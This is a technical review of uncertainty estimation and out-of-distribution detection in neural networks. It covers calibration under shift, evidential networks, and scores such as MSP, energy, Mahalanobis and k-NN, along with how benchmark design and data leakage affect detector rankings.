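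These results mostly concern calibration on corrupted images of familiar classes, and detecting new classes was harder. Most of the networks trained on MNIST digits were highly confident about images of letters from notMNIST. In a test with DNA sequences from 10 familiar and 60 unfamiliar classes of bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the answers it gave with a confidence of at least 0.9.

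### Large pretrained models

Later work suggests that ensembles still help with large pretrained models and that temperature scaling still fails under strong shift. Roschewitz and colleagues built ensembles of three classifiers, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction they used. The fine-tuned ensembles were the best calibrated overall.

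They also found that temperature scaling became one of the most reliable methods for single models under shift when they added unrelated photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the original examples, to the data used to fit T. For ensembles, the same change often made calibration worse, probably because ensembling and the texture images both lower confidence and together lower it too much.

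Newer image models can also start out underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images but had an ECE of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. With stronger image corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which brought the recent models closer to calibration. A temperature that corrects the underconfidence on clean images removes this offsetting effect. For EVA, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with the unscaled model.

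In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from ensembles in a test of 16 image encoders for satellite and aerial photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a linear last layer. Simulated cloud cover reduced mean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34 at the third of five levels and to 0.15 at the fifth. At the third level, temperature scaling barely changed the mean ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images (0.400 before and 0.403 after). Ensembles of five last layers helped somewhat at that level, but at the fifth they increased the ECE of one encoder, Prithvi, by 0.027. A Gaussian-process last layer roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

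This is a weak test of deep ensembles, because all five members received the same features from the same encoder. The setup is closer to the last-layer dropout in the 2019 benchmark, which did not improve on an ordinary network for CIFAR-10. Lehmann and colleagues also found that corruption changed both features and confidence less for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images than for other encoders. This may be because the last layer receives nearly the same input when the features hardly change. The evidence is only correlational, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but the least overconfidence of all.

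### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

The two numbers that the entropy formula produces carry much the same information in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 uncertainty methods, 12 of which allow the split. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all 12, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and so give the model less to learn from. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

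Mucsányi and colleagues then used the estimates to tell ordinary ImageNet images from mildly corrupted ones. The formula's epistemic term, which measures disagreement, was often not the best score for this, although in theory it should be. Among methods that produce a distribution over predictions, the best was a shallow ensemble, which has several output layers on one shared network. When scored with the epistemic term, it did no better than an ordinary network. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detect OOD inputs about as well as epistemic ones do, and that epistemic estimates predict disagreement among human annotators about as well as aleatoric ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for describing uncertainty with a joint distribution, notes that aleatoric scores were better at OOD detection in an appendix to the benchmark.

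One explanation is that a network may spread its probability over several classes when an image is strange. The formula counts that spread as aleatoric, even if more training examples would remove it. The corruption test is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, because blur and noise destroy information and should raise aleatoric uncertainty too.

There is also the conceptual objection that whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which is random in one model but predictable in another that includes the coin's exact physical state.

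*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two standard definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. The first is the mutual information, and the second is the part of the uncertainty that vanishes with more training data. The proof uses a hidden binary fact that fully determines the label but that no amount of deployment data reveals. For example, a scanner might use one of two colour codes that look the same in every image collected so far. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however many images arrive, yet a call to the manufacturer would remove it. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the first definition, and none of it is under the second.

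These objections matter more for deciding what to learn than for flagging unfamiliar inputs, because a system could waste label requests on images that are simply ambiguous.

Some researchers reply that the problem lies in the formula and that separate estimators can do better. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a score based on how far an input's features lie from the class averages, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The distance score also detected the corrupted images best, although it had been tuned on the same corruptions and lost its lead at the next level of severity. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains separate parts of a network to predict reducible error and lasting ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the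 two estimates on five benchmarks without harming the predictions. The approach needs some record of which labels are ambiguous, such as disagreement among annotators, but most training sets contain only one label per example.

### What evidential networks learn

A more specific criticism of evidential networks is that the amount of evidence they output does not depend on the amount of training data. Shen and colleagues showed that many of their training losses have the same optimum. In the common case it is αₖ = 1 + p(k | x)/λ, where p(k | x) is the true probability of class k and λ is the regularization strength, which engineers choose. The total evidence across classes is therefore 1/λ. With λ = 0.01, a network that reaches this optimum outputs 100 units of evidence for a familiar input, whether it was trained on a thousand images or a million. In experiments on real data, epistemic uncertainty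 stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks with a direct measurement of uncertainty. They created a simple task with a known answer, drew 100 training sets from it, and trained an ordinary network on each. The spread of the 100 predictions shows how much a prediction depends on which training data the network received.

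The evidential networks did not reproduce this spread. Without regularization, one family of losses produced almost no epistemic uncertainty, and another gave very different results when the same network was retrained on the same data. Regularization made training more stable, but the amount of uncertainty then depended on the regularization strength. Jürgens and colleagues call this amount an "uncertainty budget" that the network distributes over the training examples. The mismatch with the measured spread was especially large where there were no data.

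Evidential networks can still be good OOD detectors, because detection depends only on the order of the scores. Shen and colleagues argue that these networks work much like energy-based detectors, which learn to give familiar and unfamiliar inputs different total scores. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning to estimate the relevance of search results from clicks. It accepts the theoretical criticism but defends the method as a useful heuristic, and it uses regularization and early stopping to keep the predicted distribution from collapsing to a point.

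As a remedy, Shen and colleagues train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's epistemic uncertainty does shrink as the training set grows, and the method was among the best for OOD detection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The evidential network needs only one pass at test time, but engineers have to train the other networks first, which removes part of the reason for using it.

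### The case for epistemic AI

In *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue that a single probability distribution cannot express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard deck is 1 in 52, but an unknown deck may have missing or duplicate cards. They think a model should start from complete ignorance, reduce it only as far as the evidence allows, and output something richer than one probability per class.

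One option is a credal set, a set of probability distributions. A simple way to make one is to take the lowest and highest probability that any ensemble member gives each class. For the two-member ensembles above, each class gets a range from 0.01 to 0.99 when the members contradict each other, and the single value 0.5 when both are unsure. Like mutual information, the range depends on disagreement, so it is also narrow when all members make the same mistake. A random-set network instead assigns belief to groups of classes, such as "pneumonia or tuberculosis", without having to divide that belief between the classes in the group.

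Manchingal and colleagues object that Bayesian methods need a prior even when nothing is known, and that a poor choice can distort the results for a long time. This is a real problem when data are scarce. But they are wrong to argue that Jeffreys' prior depends on which parameters describe the problem, because Jeffreys designed it to avoid this. The criticism does apply to a uniform prior. Bayesian methods can also represent ignorance about a probability by placing a distribution over it, as in the Dirichlet example. Manchingal and colleagues accept that priors over priors could address some of their objections, but think these priors require too much computation for large or open-ended problems.

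The paper's experimental evidence is promising but limited. On CIFAR-10, four models that output ranges, credal sets or random sets generally detected OOD inputs better and were better calibrated than an ordinary network, two Bayesian methods and two kinds of ensemble. Some of the paper's authors had helped develop these four models. The paper also includes a photograph of a pug that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified as a swing with 95% confidence, while the paper's version classified it as an Arctic fox with 33%. The photograph comes from ImageNet-A, whose images were selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so the comparison was biased against the ordinary network.

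Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge that no accepted measure exists for comparing such different kinds of output, and that it is unclear whether their methods will scale to foundation models. They also call combining uncertainty with continual learning, in which a model keeps training as its data change, an "entirely open challenge" for every approach to uncertainty.

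## Scores that flag a single unfamiliar input

Most of the methods in the previous section need several networks or special training. Many detectors instead use one network already trained for its task. They compute a score from the network's response to an input, and engineers set a threshold on that score to accept a chosen share of held-out familiar inputs, usually 95%.

This procedure keeps the false alarm rate at about 5%, as long as the familiar inputs keep coming from the training distribution. The miss rate still depends on the score and on which unfamiliar inputs turn up.

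### Scores from the network's output

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), maxₖ pₖ, which is the network's confidence in its predicted class. A low value marks the input as suspicious. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2017. It works when an unfamiliar input has features of several classes, or only weak features of any class, because the network then spreads its probability across classes. It fails when the input strongly triggers one class.

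Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, whereas the energy score also uses their absolute size. For logits f₁, …, f_K it is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ),

and a higher energy counts as more suspicious. (The general formula includes a temperature, set to 1 here.) Two inputs to a three-class network show the difference:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 1, 0 | 0.999 | −8.00 |
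| 2, −5, −6 | 0.999 | −2.00 |

The bottom row is the top row with 6 subtracted from every logit, which leaves the softmax unchanged. The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to minus that logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), which proposed the score, gives a similar pair of real images. A familiar image and a house number from SVHN had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detectors on plant diseases, notes that engineers can apply the energy score to an existing classifier without retraining it.

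According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), ordinary training lowers the energy of the training examples, which is one reason to expect familiar inputs to have low energy. But the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it would be the same if every logit were 6 lower. The loss doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will have small logits.

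A formula from Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, helps to show what energy adds. They measured how far a prediction is from giving every class the same probability, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(uniform ‖ p) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ fₖ − log K.

The first term is minus the energy and the second subtracts the mean logit. Subtracting the mean logits, 3 and −3, gives 3.90 for both rows of the table. Their energies therefore differ only because of their mean logits, which do not indicate which label is right. Energy measures partly doubt about the label and partly how strongly the network responds.

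Energy also has the problem that Hein and colleagues found far from the training data. In the earlier example, two logits grew by 0.5 and 0.2 per unit of distance. If both start at zero, the energy at a distance of 30 is about −15, so an energy detector would classify the input as extremely familiar.

### Scores from the network's features

Feature scores measure how far an input's feature vector (the list of numbers that enters the last layer) is from the feature vectors of the training examples.

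The Mahalanobis score uses the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around these means. For an input with feature vector f, the score is

min_c √((f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)).

The inverse covariance gives less weight to differences in directions where familiar inputs vary a lot. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a distance of 2/2 = 1, which is ordinary. An input 2 units away along the second has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4, which is very unusual.

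A few odd training examples can distort this measure. If they raised the second standard deviation from 0.5 to 2, the second input's distance would drop from 4 to 1. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, try to correct such distortions separately for each new input. They reduce the covariance in the direction of the input's features, but only within the directions where familiar data vary least, to preserve the data's main structure.

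The nearest-neighbour score (k-NN) is the distance from the input's feature vector to the k-th closest training example. It does not assume that each class forms a single cloud with the same shape. If k is 50, an input counts as familiar only if at least 50 training examples lie nearby, so a few stray examples have little influence. However, the detector has to store the training features and search them for every input.

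The length of the feature vector can distort these comparisons. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the Mahalanobis score often correlates strongly with this length, so unfamiliar inputs with short feature vectors look familiar. Dividing every vector by its length before computing the score largely fixes the problem. However, the same step can make an energy score much less accurate. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that it cut the AUROC of energy from 0.875 to 0.649 for a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes. Energy apparently relies on the length, since shorter feature vectors produce smaller logits.

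### Density and typicality

Another approach is to train a generative model, which learns the distribution of the inputs and can assign a probability density p(x) to any image. A low density, or likelihood, counts as suspicious. This seems to be the most direct way to check whether an input came from the training distribution, and it needs no labels.

Flagging inputs to which a generative model assigns low likelihood can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles and found that the models gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. A detector that flagged low likelihoods would have ranked the CIFAR-10 images as more unfamiliar than the house numbers. The researchers traced part of the effect to SVHN's pixel values, which vary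 less than CIFAR-10's.

A simple model shows how foreign images with lower variation can receive a higher density than the model's own images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose the model treats these as independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared values, and for the model's own images that sum averages 3,072. If foreign images have the same mean but half the standard deviation, their sum averages 768. Their log density is therefore higher by (3,072 − 768)/2 = 1,152 on average, even though the model fits its own data perfectly.

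An image of all zeros has the highest density, but the model would almost never generate one. Nearly all the images it generates lie at a distance of 53 to 58 from zero, because a thin shell at that distance has far more volume than the region near the centre. The images a model would normally generate are called typical, and they need not have the highest density. A typicality test therefore flags an input if its log density is far from the average in either direction. In this example, it would flag both the all-zero image and the foreign images, which lie at a distance of about 28.

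An input can pass the test and still be atypical in other respects. An image with one value of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else has almost exactly the average log density, but it looks nothing like the model's own images.

Valdenegro-Toro also lists likelihood ratios, which compare an input's density under the main model with its density under a second model of general background patterns. The effects of patterns that raise both densities, such as large smooth areas, tend to cancel out. The relative Mahalanobis score applies a similar correction to features, using the input's distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training classes together.

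### Training with outliers

The scores so far leave the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure changes its training by adding a collection of images from outside the familiar classes. For a familiar image x with label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − (λ/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′),

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is the same as the one Huang, Park and Simeone used to lower confidence, except that it averages over the classes. With three classes and λ = 1, it equals 1.10 if the network gives each class a third, and 3.08 if it gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The network can therefore lower its loss by being unsure about the outliers, and engineers can then use the MSP as the detection score.

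An alternative trains the energy instead. It penalizes familiar images with an energy above a limit m_in and outliers with an energy below a limit m_out:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))².

If m_out is −3, an outlier with an energy of −6 adds 9 to the loss and one with an energy of −2 adds nothing. Unlike outlier exposure, this loss doesn't require the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes.

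Both methods depend on the outliers used in training resembling those the detector receives later. Training on outliers can also make a network worse at recognizing familiar classes in a new style.

### Doubt about the label and distance from the data

A handwritten digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 may be entirely familiar even though its label is uncertain. The MSP measures this uncertainty, the nearest-neighbour score measures distance, and likelihood measures density. The Mahalanobis score measures both distance and density, because under a Gaussian model with one covariance matrix for all classes, a smaller distance from a class mean corresponds to a higher density for that class. After outlier exposure, the MSP also partly reflects how much an input resembles the outliers.

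Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much this distinction matters. They tested 21 scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a common image network, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The table gives AUROCs for three of the scores. GRAM compares correlations between activations in many layers with those seen in training.

| Score | Wrong vs. correct familiar answers | OOD vs. correct familiar answers | OOD vs. wrong familiar answers |
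| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| k-NN | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

The MSP was good at finding the network's mistakes on familiar images but often failed to distinguish these mistakes from unfamiliar images. GRAM was useless for finding mistakes but detected unfamiliar images equally well whether or not the network had classified the familiar ones correctly. The MSP's failure does little harm if a system sends doubtful answers to a person, because both kinds of image need checking. It is a bigger problem if the system searches its inputs for new classes, because many of the images it collected would belong to classes it already has.

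### Near and far on ImageNet

OpenOOD, a widely used set of benchmarks, pairs familiar image collections with near-OOD and far-OOD ones. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the near sets are SSB-hard, which contains similar classes from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO, which people checked by hand. The far sets include iNaturalist (photographs of plants) and Textures (surface patterns). Park and colleagues reprint these results for one ResNet-50, with the AUROC before the slash and the FPR95 after it:

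| Score | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.721 / 74% | 0.800 / 57% | 0.884 / 43% | 0.824 / 61% |
| Energy | 0.721 / 77% | 0.797 / 61% | 0.906 / 31% | 0.887 / 46% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.485 / 92% | 0.624 / 79% | 0.637 / 74% | 0.898 / 43% |
| k-NN | 0.626 / 83% | 0.796 / 58% | 0.864 / 41% | 0.971 / 17% |

The ranking of the scores almost reverses from one set to another. On Textures, k-NN was by far the best of the four and the MSP the worst, while on SSB-hard the MSP had the lowest FPR95 and Mahalanobis was slightly worse than guessing. Patterned surfaces probably produce features unlike those of ordinary photographs, which distance-based scores can detect. An animal from a new but similar class has features much like those of familiar animals, so these scores are little help in flagging it.

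Newer networks do much better on these sets, but a harder test appeared in September 2026. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues looked for unfamiliar images inside ImageNet's own validation set. An earlier review had found no valid ImageNet class for 2,597 of the set's 50,000 images. Annotators examined these using reverse image searches and language-model descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One was a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

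They tested eight classifiers with 21 scores each, using 48,365 other validation images as the familiar set. The table shows the best result among the 21 scores for a ResNet-50 and for EVA02-L, a larger and newer network.

| Unfamiliar images | ResNet-50 AUROC | ResNet-50 FPR95 | EVA02-L AUROC | EVA02-L FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist (far) | 0.938 | 31.4% | 0.998 | 1.2% |
| Textures (far) | 0.912 | 33.7% | 0.941 | 21.2% |
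| NINCO (near) | 0.865 | 59.4% | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 0.783 | 73.1% | 0.927 | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) | 0.742 | 80.2% | 0.842 | 65.0% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best score for each set after seeing the results. Someone running a detector couldn't do this without already knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect. The new images are also especially hard, because ImageNet's labellers had already got each one wrong. The training images went through a similar process, so the networks may have learned from some barbs labelled as rays.

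FPR95 and AUROC can lead to different conclusions about which score is better. For EVA02-L on the new images, energy and Mahalanobis had nearly the same FPR95 (67.2% and 66.7%), but their AUROCs were 0.689 and 0.833.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision–language models, which compare an image with written class names. Such a model can be used to detect unfamiliar images by adding a list of "negative" names for things outside the familiar classes. The score is A/(A + B), where A is the image's total similarity to the familiar names and B is its total similarity to the negative ones. The mean FPR95 was 74.6% with negative names from a general dictionary, 58.6% when a language model listed 20 close relatives of each familiar class, and 13.8% with the true names of the unfamiliar objects. The models could therefore tell most of these objects apart from familiar ones, but only when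 given the right names in advance.

### How benchmark design changes the ranking

The definitions of near and far affect the results. Park and colleagues note that OpenOOD splits its ImageNet sets by how hard they are to detect and not strictly by similarity of meaning, so near sets are harder partly by definition. For CIFAR-100, where the split follows meaning and appearance, *AOE* (2026), which proposes a way to relabel training outliers, reports that the MSP detected near sets better than far ones. The AUROC was 0.803 on near sets and 0.778 on far ones, with FPR95s of 54.8% and 58.7%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the far sets were easier as usual (AUROC 0.907 against 0.880).

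A network's training also affects how well these scores work. In the experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the kind of unfamiliar data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the combination of network and score explained another 21%, far more than the network or the score did alone. Several leading scores worked best on networks trained with the original ResNet-50 recipe, which researchers usually use to develop and test them. Recipes that blend training images raised accuracy but made the logits and features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports similar instability in vision–language models, where the best detector changed with the choice of familiar images.

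Many scores also have settings that need tuning, such as the number of neighbours. OpenOOD tunes them on a separate set of unfamiliar images whose classes don't appear in the test. This is fairer than tuning on the test images, as some earlier studies did, but in practice there may be no unfamiliar images to tune on.

A more basic problem is that some images labelled unfamiliar show familiar things, so a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. The NINCO paper cleaned samples from 11 popular test sets by removing every image that contained an object from an ImageNet class. On the cleaned samples, the average FPR95 of EVA02-L fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On Textures alone it fell from 21.2% to 9.7%, which explains why this far set looked harder than NINCO in the table above.

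The opposite mistake is to call a class unfamiliar after training on it. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found this mistake while testing a document classifier, after a detector reached an AUROC of only 0.326 on memos. The memos were supposed to be unfamiliar, but they were in the training data, so they looked more familiar than the held-out familiar documents. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the classifier, the same detector reached 0.911, and the AUROC of k-NN rose from 0.634 to 0.924. This mistake does not seem common in standard image benchmarks. A check of 24 dataset pairs raised suspicion about only one, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which is hard even without a leak.

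Leakage through pretraining is harder to rule out. EVA02-L and another network, ConvNeXtV2-L, learned labels from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that supplied SSB-hard and a further test set called ImageNet-OOD. A third network, DINOv3, learned from images without labels before its last layer was trained on the 1,000 familiar classes. Their best FPR95s on three near sets differ in a telling way:

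| Network | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | SSB-hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 33.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 17.0% | 25.7% | 41.8% |
| DINOv3 | 18.1% | 38.4% | 51.4% |

The three are almost equal on NINCO, but the networks that had learned ImageNet-21k labels did much better on the two sets taken from that collection. We would expect this if they had already learned some of the "unfamiliar" classes, but it isn't proof, because the networks also differ in design and in how much of each network was trained on the familiar classes.

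Vision–language models are trained on data from much of the web, so test images of everyday objects almost unavoidably overlap with their training data. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) therefore recommends testing them on specialized images, such as tissue samples and satellite photographs.

Success on photographs may not carry over to specialized data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials, and none had a mean AUROC above 0.55 with any type of network. On common image benchmarks, similar detectors often exceed 0.85.

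## Can a model recognise unfamiliar inputs it was never shown?

The scores above have different weaknesses, which also vary with the test set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no score, however well designed, will be reliable if it comes from a classifier trained only on familiar classes.

A classifier learns features that separate its own classes. Training does not reward features that would separate those classes from everything else, so an unfamiliar input may have the same features as a familiar one. For example, a network trained to tell trucks from cars may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog shares the features it uses to identify trucks. A feature score measures how unusual an input's features are, and an output score measures doubt about which familiar label is right. Either score may correlate with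 the probability that the input came from a different distribution, but neither is that probability.

This argument is about what training rewards. In practice, networks also learn features they don't strictly need, and a network with a thousand classes needs far more features than a network with two. The argument therefore shows that detection can fail, but experiments are needed to find out how often.

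### Features the classifier never needed

Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of the test images correctly. They then showed it images of dogs. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without using any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, and the features it extracted from the dog images overlapped almost entirely with those from the cat images. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

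Having only three classes favours the argument, so tests on networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes matter more. For four such networks, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that, unlike a real detector, learns from the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder test sets. Li and colleagues call the shortfall, 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might use the same features to find differences that a linear one misses.

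A second source of error is that the Mahalanobis score uses every direction in the feature space, although only a few directions distinguish any given set of unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues kept only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions of variation, choosing whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Engineers would therefore have to know which unfamiliar images to expect before they could choose the right directions.

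Balachandran found a similar gap in documents, text and images. In 19 settings without the leak described earlier, a linear classifier trained with the answers detected the unfamiliar class with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without the answers matched it. The gap was small for memos (0.985 against 0.937 for the best detector) but large for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware (0.882 against 0.51 to 0.60 for the detectors).

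### Doubt about the label

Output scores are also a poor way to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones whose labels are uncertain. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify them. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other familiar images, and the output scores separated them from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

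Networks can also be about as confident on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones. A small network trained on cars and trucks gave dogs nearly the same confidence scores as trucks. Networks trained on ImageNet were as confident about pictures of stripes from the Textures dataset as about familiar photographs, and every output score was close to chance at telling the two apart.

Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and over 60% for energy, entropy and the largest logit. FPR95 varied widely between models. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit had an FPR95 of 84.6% for a ResNet-18 but 44.8% for the largest network tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale image data.

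Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs. On SNLI, a set of pairs based on image captions, all four output scores had an FPR95 of 95% to 96%. A random score would also accept 95% of these pairs, so at this threshold none of the four separated them from familiar pairs better than chance. On QNLI, which pairs questions with text from Wikipedia, the FPR95 was 83% to 88% in the paper's table but above 92% in its text.

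The SNLI result is weaker evidence against the argument than it appears. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so BART can classify these pairs correctly, and high confidence is appropriate when it does. QNLI is a better test of the argument because BART's three labels don't fit its task.

### Proposed remedies

Epistemic uncertainty measures ignorance rather than ambiguity, so it seems a natural remedy. However, methods that estimate it from disagreement between models can get worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as the familiar data grow. Fewer models fit the larger dataset, and those that remain agree more, even on unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, only one solution would typically remain for a network with a fixed number of parameters. Its epistemic uncertainty would then be zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones.

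The earlier example of a Laplace approximation shows how this happens. The rate at which two logits diverged had a standard deviation of 0.3, so confidence levelled off at 0.84. Such standard deviations usually shrink with the square root of the number of examples. With four times as many examples, the standard deviation would be 0.15 and confidence would level off at 0.98. With a hundred times as many, confidence would level off at practically 1.

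Li and colleagues observed the same trend when they fitted a last layer with a Laplace approximation to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training examples, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

However, a model that estimates a separate probability for each region of the input space would stay uncertain about a region with no training examples, however many fell elsewhere. Distance-aware networks such as SNGP are designed to behave similarly, but they would still confuse the dogs and cats above if they gave both the same features.

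Li and colleagues used outlier exposure to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. The model became better at detecting most sets of new classes, though not MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers. But its accuracy on familiar classes in new conditions, such as blurred images or photographs from another collection, fell by over 10%.

How well an added "unknown" class works also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the unknown class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

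The most successful remedy is pretraining on broad data. Li and colleagues accept that it generally improves detection, because a network that has seen more kinds of image learns more features that could distinguish a new class. But it did not remove the problem in their tests. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95, and the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle.

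Networks such as EVA02-L do better on these images, but they had already learned labels from the collection the images came from. Pretraining may help partly because it leaves fewer inputs unfamiliar. That is useful in practice, but it does not show that a network can recognise a kind of input it has never seen.

### Why a density is not enough

A generative model avoids the problem of label uncertainty because it estimates the density p(x) of familiar inputs directly. Li and colleagues use an example to show that a perfect estimate can still make a worse detector than a bad one. Familiar inputs are numbers drawn from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and unfamiliar inputs are drawn from N(2, 1). The model is N(μ, 1), and the detector flags inputs that have low density under the model, which are those far from μ.

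An unfamiliar input y gets a more suspicious score than a familiar input x if (y − μ)² > (x − μ)², or equivalently if

(y − x)(y + x − 2μ) > 0.

The two factors are independent and normally distributed, with means 2 and 2 − 2μ, and each has variance 2. The AUROC is the probability that they have the same sign. The table compares the AUROC with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model, μ²/2, which measures how badly the model fits.

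| μ | Divergence | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| towards −∞ | towards ∞ | 0.921 |

The perfect model (μ = 0) treats −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Moving μ to the left worsens the fit but corrects this, because the detector then flags mainly large numbers. Moving μ to the right by the same amount makes the detector useless. The familiar data don't show which direction is better.

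The quantity we want is the probability that x is unfamiliar. If π is the share of unfamiliar inputs and u(x) is their density, Bayes' rule gives

P(unfamiliar | x) = πu(x) / (πu(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

Suppose half of all inputs are unfamiliar. The density of familiar inputs, p(x), is 0.054 at both −2 and 2, but the probability that an input is unfamiliar is about 0.2% at −2 and 88% at 2. A model of familiar inputs estimates p(x) but not the density of unfamiliar inputs, u(x), or their share of all inputs, π, so it can't show which of the two inputs is more likely to be unfamiliar. A likelihood ratio uses a second model in place of u(x), which helps only to the extent that this model resembles the unfamiliar inputs.

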